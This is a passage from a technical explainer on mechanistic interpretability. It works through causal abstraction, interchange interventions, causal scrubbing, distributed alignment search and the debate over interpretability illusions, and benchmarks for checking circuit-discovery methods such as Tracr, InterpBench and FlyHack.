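For inputs 7 and 4, the neurons hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. The paper simplifies this network in steps. It drops $y_3$, since the sum can be computed directly from the inputs, and merges $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable. It then reduces that variable to a yes-or-no value for whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The final algorithm outputs the first number if the value is yes and the second if it is no.

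This algorithm predicts every output correctly, but the last step fails the paper's definition. If we run the network on (7, 4) but replace $y_1$ and $y_2$ with their values for (2, 9), which are 0 and 7, it outputs $\tfrac12(0+7+11) = 9$. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the answer to no, so it outputs the second number, 4. The results differ because the network uses the size of the gap between the numbers as well as which one is larger. An algorithm that keeps the gap, adds it to the sum and halves the result correctly predicts 9.

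### An early test on BERT

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tried interchange interventions on a language task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The labels in their dataset come from an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results in a tree, so they could use the hypothesis that the network carries out this algorithm.

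After further training on this task, the language model BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, got 46.3%. The best earlier model, which had the tree built into its structure, had scored 80.2%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did so well because it had learned to compare phrases in a similar way.

Suppose the first sentence is "every baker eats no bread" and the second is "every angry baker eats no bread". The first implies the second, because "baker" covers "angry baker". If we swap in the opposite relation, where the first phrase is narrower, the algorithm's answer changes to "neither". If BERT represents this relation somewhere and uses it, swapping the activations there should change its answer in the same way.

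For each phrase and location they considered, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried the swap on all million ordered pairs. Because they didn't expect every swap to work, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked in both directions, and required at least one of those swaps to change the answer. BERT had groups of a significant size for almost every phrase, while the LSTM's were much smaller. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location, but the swaps worked at only a few.

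These results support only a partial match, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the largest successful group of examples afterwards also favours the hypothesis by leaving out those that don't fit. They tested one variable at a time, so they didn't show that BERT combines all the phrases as the tree does.

Testing one variable at a time can fail to rule out a false hypothesis. Erik and co-authors give an example in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Their network runs five copies of the same calculation and outputs the majority result, so swapping one copy's result never changes the output. They construct a false algorithm that assigns the five copies different roles, but whose output is also unchanged by any single swap. It passes every one-variable test, and only swapping several variables together shows that it is wrong.

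### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Researchers can also use swaps to train a network to follow an algorithm they have chosen. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes this method, called interchange intervention training. During training, researchers swap activations in the network and use the algorithm's output after the matching swap as the correct answer.

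The toy adders show how this differs from ordinary training. Keep the three units fixed at $a+b$, $a+b+c$ and $c$, and train only their output weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The output is

$$y = w_1(a+b) + w_2(a+b+c) + w_3 c.$$

This is the right sum for every input if $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $w_2 + w_3 = 1$. Training on sums therefore doesn't determine whether the network just outputs unit 2, with weights (0, 1, 0), or adds units 1 and 3, with weights (1, 0, 1). Infinitely many mixtures of the two also give the right sum.

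Now add one swap. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), unit 1 becomes 9 while units 2 and 3 stay at 6 and 3. Since $w_1 = w_3 = 1 - w_2$, the output is

$$9w_1 + 6w_2 + 3w_3 = 12 - 6w_2.$$

The algorithm's answer is 12, so $w_2$ must be 0. A single swap has ruled out every solution except the one that adds units 1 and 3.

In a real network, training also adjusts the earlier layers, so that the chosen location comes to hold the chosen variable. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) reports using the method on a task with handwritten digits and on a simple agent that moves around, and also to train smaller models to imitate larger ones. Researchers can also use the method to make networks with a known mechanism, and then check other interpretability methods on them.

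The method requires researchers to already have an algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. It also doesn't show how a network would have solved the task without the extra training. According to Geiger and colleagues, as of 2025 no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training objective designed around interpretability.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different test called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis again consists of an algorithm and a claim about which parts of the network match its variables. If the hypothesis is right, we should be able to replace many activations without affecting the output. A part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can take its activation from a random input. A part that supposedly holds a variable can take its activation from any input for which that variable has the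 same value. Researchers make all these replacements at once and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

Consider the hypothesis that a toy adder computes its answer by adding units 1 and 3, and that unit 2 is irrelevant. For the input (1, 2, 3), the replacements could be:

| Unit | Role in the hypothesis | Inputs to choose from | Example | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds $a+b$ | Any with $a+b=3$ | (0, 3, 8) | 3 |
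| 2 | Irrelevant | Any | (4, 5, 6) | 15 |
| 3 | Holds $c$ | Any with $c=3$ | (7, 7, 3) | 3 |

The network that adds units 1 and 3 still outputs 6, but the network that outputs unit 2 now gives 15. Across all possible inputs and replacements, the first network is always right, while the second is right only 5.5% of the time, when the random input happens to have the same total. So causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis only for the network where it is true.

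In a deeper network, causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and resamples the inputs to each part as well. If one part feeds two later parts, each of them can receive a version of it from a different input. This creates combinations that swapping whole activations can't produce, so causal scrubbing can detect some errors that interchange interventions miss. But the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

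### What each test lets through

Causal scrubbing never changes the value of a variable in the hypothesis, so it can show that the listed parts are enough, but not that the network uses all of them. Suppose someone claims that the network that outputs unit 2 computes the total twice, once from units 1 and 3 and once from unit 2, and averages the results. Causal scrubbing can then replace unit 2 only with an activation for the same total. The output stays right for every input, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the network ignores units 1 and 3.

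An interchange intervention reveals this mistake. Suppose we run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) but set unit 1 to the value it takes on the source input (4, 5, 6). Under the hypothesis, the output should be the average of $9+3$ and 6, which is 9, but the network still outputs 6.

At the extreme, the hypothesis could be that every part of the network matters and holds all the information it receives. The only replacements allowed would then change nothing, so the score would be perfect, but we would have learned nothing about the network. A commenter defending causal scrubbing on Erik's post replies that the method could also use replacements that don't preserve the variables, but that nobody has written up this extension yet.

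Causal scrubbing also usually compares average performance before and after the replacements, so errors can cancel out. If the loss rises from 1 to 3 on one prompt and falls from 3 to 1 on another, the average stays at 2. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt would avoid this without any other change to the method.

IIA has a different weakness, because it compares only final outputs. For example, someone could claim that unit 2, which is unused in the network that adds units 1 and 3, holds the product $a \times b$. The algorithm doesn't use the product and the network doesn't use unit 2, so their outputs agree after every swap. The hypothesis has an IIA of 100%, and causal scrubbing accepts it too.

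This claim fails the full definition of causal abstraction, which requires the two routes to agree on every variable. Unit 2 holds $a+b+c$, which is 3 for both (1, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The products are 2 and 0, so the unit's activation can't be translated into a product. IIA can therefore be perfect even when the proposed algorithm includes an intermediate step that the network doesn't compute, particularly if that step has little effect on the output.

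Erik has proposed checking each step of the computation separately, with explicit translations for the intermediate values. This would catch the invented product. But if a network averages two copies of a mechanism, an explanation that mentions only one will often pass the step-by-step test. The test also treats small errors differently from a test of the final output. For example, two programs might simulate a double pendulum, which moves chaotically, and differ only in how precisely they store numbers. Every step matches almost perfectly, but the simulated pendulums eventually end up in completely different positions. One program would therefore pass the step-by-step test as a description of the other, but fail a test of the final output.

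The right verdict depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who plans to edit activations needs to know how the edits will change the output, so tests based on the output make sense. Someone who wants to know what kind of calculation the network does would probably accept the less precise pendulum. Erik also doubts that the strictest test is always best, since passing it could require including much more of the network in the explanation, and nobody knows how much the extra strictness helps with unfamiliar inputs.

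### Two inputs that are always equal

Even the full definition can accept a description that seems to name the wrong cause. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1 and are equal in every case we consider. The network copies $x_1$ to a hidden unit $x_3$ and then to the output. It also copies $x_2$ to a hidden unit $x_4$, which has no outgoing connections.

The proposed algorithm has one input, which it copies to an intermediate variable and then to the output. If we match the algorithm's input to $x_1$ and its intermediate variable to $x_3$, it describes the network well. We could instead match its input to $x_2$. On the input (0, 0), both the algorithm and the network output 0. If we set $x_3$ and the intermediate variable to 1, both output 1. They also agree on every other permitted test, so the algorithm counts as a valid abstraction, even though it implies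 that $x_2$ produces the output.

The input (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. A similar mistake could go undetected in a language model. If every harmful request in a test set also contained a swear word, the hypothesis that the model refuses because of the swearing might pass every test.

Adding the condition that $x_1 = x_2$ keeps the explanation from making false predictions, but it still gets the cause of the output wrong. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 because of $x_1$, and you can see from the network's connections that $x_2$ has no effect.

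Another response, correct but incomplete, is that no test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee anything about the rest. For any algorithm that passes, we could build a network that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on a new one. But the description fails on (1, 0) because it is already wrong about how the network produces its answers on the inputs we did test.

Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions suggest a partial remedy, which is to require the two routes to agree for every possible input to the low-level model. This would include (1, 0) and rule out the false match, and the toy network has only four inputs to test. But a language model accepts almost any string of tokens, and an explanation of how the model answers ordinary questions shouldn't necessarily fail because of how the model behaves on gibberish. Networks can also learn shortcuts that work on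 nearly all normal inputs, and a correct account of such a shortcut will be wrong about the exceptions.

The puzzle therefore counts more against treating a passed test as proof of a mechanism than against using the tests at all. Researchers who suspect two possible causes can look for inputs that separate them, just as changing the source from (4, 5, 6) to (4, 5, 9) separated the two hypotheses about addition. This only works for hypotheses they have thought of. It also requires a limit on how complicated the alignment map from activations to variables can be, because without one almost any algorithm can be made to fit.

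## How is a variable located when it is spread over many neurons?

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must know which activations to swap. This was easy in the toy adders because each unit held one quantity. In a trained network, a variable often lies along a direction that involves many neurons, and those neurons also help carry other variables. Swapping one neuron's activation therefore only partly changes several variables.

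Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true:

$$h_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, x_1 - \sin 20^\circ\, x_2, \quad h_2 = \sin 20^\circ\, x_1 + \cos 20^\circ\, x_2, \quad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

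It outputs "true" if $o$ is above zero, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where $o$ is 0.08. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines the two.

With the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1), swapping the algorithm's first variable changes its answer to "true". If we swap neuron 1 in the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The output is −0.26, so the network's answer is still "false". The swap fails for only this one of the 16 possible pairs, but that is enough to show that neuron 1 doesn't hold the first variable.

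The network's weights rotate the point $(x_1, x_2)$ by 20°, so we can recover the inputs by rotating the activations back:

$$y_1 = \cos 20^\circ\, h_1 + \sin 20^\circ\, h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -\sin 20^\circ\, h_1 + \cos 20^\circ\, h_2 = x_2.$$

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Swapping $y_1$ gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The output is now 0.08, or "true", as the algorithm predicts. This swap works for all 16 pairs.

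### Learning the rotation

Here we could read the angle from the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it from examples. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are a layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap is

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\circ R h_b + m \circ R h_s\big].$$

The matrix $R$ rotates the activations. The list $m$ has a 1 for each rotated coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The general version takes several sources at once and copies a different variable from each.

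Training looks for the rotation that minimises

$$L(R) = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{h \leftarrow h^*}(b),\; A_{v \leftarrow v(s)}(b)\big).$$

The first term is the network's output after the swap, and the second is the algorithm's output after the matching swap of its variable $v$. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. Interchange intervention training uses a similar loss to change the network, but DAS keeps the network fixed and changes only the rotation.

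More than one rotation can get a perfect score. In the two-neuron network, any angle between 14° and 23° gives the right answer for all 16 pairs, because the test checks only whether the output is above zero.

### Equal pairs and entailed words

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects as input and outputs whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$. The formula is true for A, A, B, B because both pairs are equal, and for A, B, C, D because neither pair is. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. The table gives the best IIA in the network's first layer for this algorithm and two others.

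| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best groups of neurons in a search | Neurons closest to the DAS solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Left equality only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

A researcher who could only swap neurons might have rejected the right algorithm. But these scores come from the data used to train the rotations, and each is the best of three runs.

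To test whether the "left equality" coordinates stored the objects themselves, the researchers trained a second rotation to find the first object's identity within those coordinates. Its IIA was only 51%, so the network seems to represent the equality itself.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates with an IIA of 100% for whether the first word implies the second. But the second rotation could recover a word's identity from those coordinates with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT was storing the two words' identities side by side, so swapping the coordinates replaced both words and, with them, the relation between them.

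### A price check in Alpaca

DAS needs to know how many coordinates to swap, and trying every number is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number during training. For a single variable, coordinate $i$ gets a weight of roughly

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(i-b)/\beta}},$$

where $b$ is a learned boundary. If $b$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 1, coordinates 2 and 4 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the swap copies each of them partly. Training gradually lowers $\beta$ towards zero, which pushes the weights to 1 and 0.

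They used it on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked the model to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly:

| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
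| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits, stored together | 72% | About 60% |

The first two algorithms fit much better, and they are compatible, since the first only leaves out one of the second's variables. The IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. Each figure is the best across many layers and positions, which inflates the results for all four algorithms.

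The stronger evidence is that the rotations kept working in new situations. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 had an IIA of 94%, and 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The two-limit algorithm still scored 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". When the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

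The researchers also ran the search on a model of the same size with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The IIA reached up to 69%, though always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. They even found coordinates that made the random model favour the words "dog" and "give". But the IIA fell to zero on every test with new prompts.

### Choosing the coordinates and the place

Later variants leave more choices to training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a variant for several variables, in this case the positions of sounds in a sequence. It assigns each rotated coordinate either to one position or to a leftover group that is never swapped.

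Researchers also have to decide which token's activations to rotate. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second transformer to choose the tokens and construct the features. The method set a new best score on the RAVEL benchmark. They acknowledge that such a powerful method could add new information to the model instead of finding what is there, and they describe design decisions meant to reduce this risk.

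A search with more freedom can still fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in two versions of a model that did four-digit arithmetic. The search selected about half of the coordinates in each version, but on new problems the swaps gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. As Wu and colleagues note, a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is missing. The network might represent it non-linearly, or the researchers might have proposed the wrong algorithm.

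### Waking a dormant pathway

A successful search can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

Only unit 3 carries $x$ to the output. Unit 1 also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is dormant (zero for every input).

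Now suppose DAS chooses the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping along a direction of length 1 gives

$$h^* = h_b + \big(v\cdot(h_s - h_b)\big)\,v.$$

For a base of 1 and a source of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Swapping unit 3 would also give 5. The direction picks up information about the source from unit 1 and affects the output through unit 2, although neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run.

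Transformer MLPs have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position to avoid. Makelov and colleagues studied this task at layer 8, where the MLP had seemed to contribute almost nothing. They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream to carry the position, then tested both on new names and templates.

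| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

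A fall of 100% means that the right name no longer leads on average. The MLP direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the name movers can't read. It also closely matched a separately calculated direction, the one that most affects the name movers' attention. DAS therefore found a convincing representation in the residual stream but a suspicious one in the MLP.

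Makelov and colleagues expect suspicious directions to be common, because when one component passes information to another, any MLP between them also receives it. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The same geometry may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. In GPT-2 XL, a well-known editing method had much the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and the effect nearly vanished without the direction's disconnected part.

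### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, argue that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look like an illusion. In the copying network, only the direction along (0, 2, 1) affects the output. The part of unit 3 that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swapped using this shorter vector, the output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so unit 3 seemed to fail the test.

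This result depends on the vector's length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction has the same connected part after rescaling, so it also passes. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, though their calculation gives the wrong reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP can write in hundreds of directions.

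Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. By their standards, an IIA of 4% means the search failed. They also warn that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate a small effect. If the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its lead falls by about half, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer.

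In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that often did change GPT-2 XL's answer from one fact to another. But they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction could simply make the model give the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. So neither experiment shows that a misleading direction in a language model can have a high IIA on new inputs.

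Wu and colleagues also repeated the IOI search and got similar results, with an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They found that the position information was spread across the attention heads in layer 8. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10, two of the known S-inhibition heads, lowered IIA the most, but a direction within any single head had an IIA of 0%, and one within those two heads together had less than 20%.

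The remaining dispute is about what counts as part of the mechanism. The copying network's output can be written as $x - x + x$, with two contributions that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues think the supposed illusion is a real fact about such a network, since no set of coordinates is more correct than another. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, where a rotation can give the misleading direction the role of unit 3. They think the distinction is meaningful in GPT-2, because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream's, and it seems unlikely that every MLP along the way contains contributions that cancel.

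### Checking a learned subspace

Both sides want evidence beyond a good fit to the training examples. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a given position must pass through it. They also recommend then checking which components write to the direction found and which read from it. Wu and colleagues insist on many training examples and separate test examples.

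A random direction can be too easy a comparison, because it isn't fitted to any data. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a false hint that an expert had picked a particular wrong answer. He then looked for a direction that carried the hint while the model explained its choice. In the most promising case, this direction had a clearly larger effect than a matched random one. He then scrambled the labels for which hint each prompt contained and fitted a new direction in the same way. The new direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. He also recommends choosing the layer before seeing which interventions work, and reporting how much each one changes the activations.

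A direction might also carry more than the variable researchers are looking for. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for this with facts about cities, people and other things. If a direction represents a city's continent, swapping in Tokyo's value should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". The same swap should leave "People in Paris speak" with the answer "French". The benchmark averages the two success rates:

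$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),$$

where Cause is how often the chosen attribute changes as intended and Iso is how often the others stay the same.

On new prompts for Llama2-7B, swapping the entire activation scored 39.5%, sparse autoencoders 46.8% and DAS 57.3%. A version of DAS that also trains the other attributes to stay the same scored 65.6%. A swap that never changed anything would score about 50%, with a perfect Iso and a Cause near zero, so these results are weaker than they look. Using more coordinates generally raised Cause but lowered Iso, so a large subspace can look successful if only Cause is measured.

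Ordinary DAS often changed attributes other than the intended one. Swapping its "continent" subspace, for example, also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The extra training reduced such side effects, but no method could cleanly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The model may store these attributes as linked. For example, if Paris were in Japan, we would expect its people to speak Japanese.

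Averages can also hide where an algorithm fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) runs DAS and then connects two inputs if swapping between them works in both directions. The algorithm describes the network on groups of well-connected inputs and needs revising on the rest.

All these checks matter more as the search becomes more flexible. The rotation matrix for Alpaca has 16.8 million entries, enough for the search to fit a lot of accidental structure. In the original DAS experiments, the search did no better than chance on small random networks, but its IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that in DAS, a map that fits well counts as sufficient evidence for the algorithm. A false algorithm is harder to fit when the map is restricted to a rotation and a few of its coordinates than when it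 can be any non-linear function.

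## How can the methods themselves be checked?

Scrambled labels and random weights can reveal that a search finds variables that aren't there, but they can't show that it has found the right ones, because nobody knows how Alpaca really checks a price. If two methods give different explanations of the same network, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare this to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape. They and others have therefore looked for networks in which at least part of the right answer is known.

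### Searching for circuits automatically

Having a known correct answer to compare against matters most when a program searches for the circuit and no person checks each step. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit by hand, but later methods treat the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and automatically search for the edges that matter.

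ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method from 2023, starts with the whole network and prunes its graph one edge at a time, working backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. When either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order of the search.

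Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster. It applies the gradient-based estimate from attribution patching to every edge at once, and researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. It also has the same errors as attribution patching. For example, if the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1)$ and patching moves $a$ from 0 to 3, EAP estimates an effect of 0 instead of 2. A variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the original and patched values. In this example, the gradients at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$.

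If researchers know the true circuit, they can score such a ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr produces a network with a known circuit by translating a short program directly into transformer weights, without any training. The programs use a language called RASP, whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do. This one calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

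```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line looks at each token separately, so Tracr turns it into an MLP. The other two lines combine information from several positions, so they become an attention head. The `select` line determines which positions the head attends to, and the `aggregate` line makes it average the values of `is_x` there. For the input "x a c x", the network computes:

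| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network also has an attention layer before this MLP and another MLP after the head, because its layers have to alternate. Neither does anything, so if a circuit-finding method includes either of them, its result is wrong.

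Few trained networks are organized this simply. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and the answer. Every variable keeps its own dimension in every layer, even where nothing uses it, so there is no superposition. Most of the weights and activations are zero. A method could therefore do well just by picking out the nonzero parts, which would not help in a language model.

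Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. The program above worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its intermediate activations no longer matched the original's. The original network used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as a single number. The compressed network was more like a trained one, but the program no longer reliably described how it worked.

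### Training a network to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train the weights of a network while controlling which parts carry out the algorithm. They build on interchange intervention training, which swaps only the parts meant to hold the algorithm's variables, so the other parts can still affect the output.

For example, suppose the algorithm computes $3x+2$, and a network does so with three units:

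$$A = 3x, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x, \qquad y = A + B + C + 2.$$

Only $A$ is supposed to belong to the circuit. If we run the network on $x = 1$ but take $A$ from a run on $x = 5$, the output is $15 + 1 - 1 + 2 = 17$, as the algorithm predicts. But if we instead take $B$ from the run on $x = 5$, the output changes from 5 to 9. So $B$ also matters, which the original training would never have revealed.

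Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps the parts outside the circuit and penalises the network if its answer changes. They used it to train 86 small transformers, 85 on RASP programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They trained the main set of 16 until every swap on the validation data had the intended result. In the one task where they compared weights, the new network's weights looked much more like an ordinary trained network's than Tracr's did.

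Even these circuits may not be completely right. Replacing the activations of parts outside the circuit with averages had no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did. Zero ablation is often unreliable, so this doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could be in either the circuits or the test.

On the 16 networks, ACDC found the true edges better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network it can switch off. Earlier comparisons, based mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, but plain EAP did badly. Plain EAP depends on gradients, and these networks had unusually small ones, possibly because they had been trained until they were perfect. Its poor result may therefore be due as much to how Gupta and colleagues made the networks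 as to the method.

### Testing every connection

Researchers can also start with an ordinary trained network, as long as it is small enough to test every part. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did this with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its wiring follows a map of the fly's real neurons, and its 734 free parameters were trained to estimate motion in film clips. It has 604 classes of connection, each covering all the connections from one type of cell to another. Dhawan intervened on each class separately in ten trained versions of the model, measured the effects on two responses to moving stripes, and compared those effects with the scores from gradient-based methods.

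The agreement depended heavily on whether the score and the experiment used the same replacement. Suppose a connection carries a current $I$, and the output changes by $g$ for each unit of current. Then EAP's estimates are

$$\text{set to zero: } gI, \qquad \text{replace with } r\text{: } g(I - r).$$

If one connection carries a current of 10 during the test clip and also averages 10 in other clips, setting it to zero looks very damaging, but replacing it with its average changes nothing. Another connection might carry 3 during the test clip and average 0 in other clips. With $g = 1$ for both, setting them to zero gives scores of 10 and 3, while replacing them with their averages gives scores of 0 and 3.

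Dhawan's main experiments replaced each connection's current with its average from other clips. Scores designed for setting connections to zero had an average rank correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Scores designed for replacement with the average reached 0.872. The mismatched scores still ranked most of the important connections fairly high, with an AUROC of 0.933 for the true top 20, compared with 0.970 for the matched scores. So a mismatch may not matter much for making a shortlist, but it makes the estimated effect sizes nearly meaningless. Even the matched scores placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20.

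Exhaustive testing didn't settle which connections mattered most either. Dhawan made three lists of the 20 most important connections, one each for replacing currents with zeros, averages, and currents from another stimulus. On average, only five to seven connections were in all three lists.

Selecting connections by their individual effects also didn't produce a small circuit. Dhawan kept the connections with the largest measured effects and set all the others to zero. A median of 320 connections were needed to reproduce the model's responses to at least six of eight clips. Testing connections together might find a smaller circuit, but the 604 classes form 182,106 pairs, even before larger groups are considered.

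When Dhawan replaced the removed currents with their averages from the same clip, the circuits were much smaller. A search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the model that reads out the motion. The averages had supplied information about the clip, so the circuits didn't have to carry it from the eye.

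Dhawan compared 50 versions of flyvis, all with the same wiring but separately trained parameters. A search for a small set of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of the model's motion-detecting cells succeeded in only 25 versions. When the motion-detecting cells were silenced, 40 versions could reproduce their normal response to at most two of eight clips, but two versions could still reproduce six. Silencing these cells also removes some of the readout's direct inputs, so it doesn't isolate the role of the rest of the circuit. Still, anyone who had studied only one version could easily have drawn a conclusion that was wrong for many of the others.

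### A language model with known neurons

Neither compiled programs nor the fly model process ordinary text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories in which each MLP has 8,192 neurons but uses at most eight at a time. At every token, the network keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. (Weight-sparse language models instead limit the number of connections.)

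Most of the neurons seem to have a recognisable meaning. Korznikov and colleagues had another language model describe a neuron based on text that activated it, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

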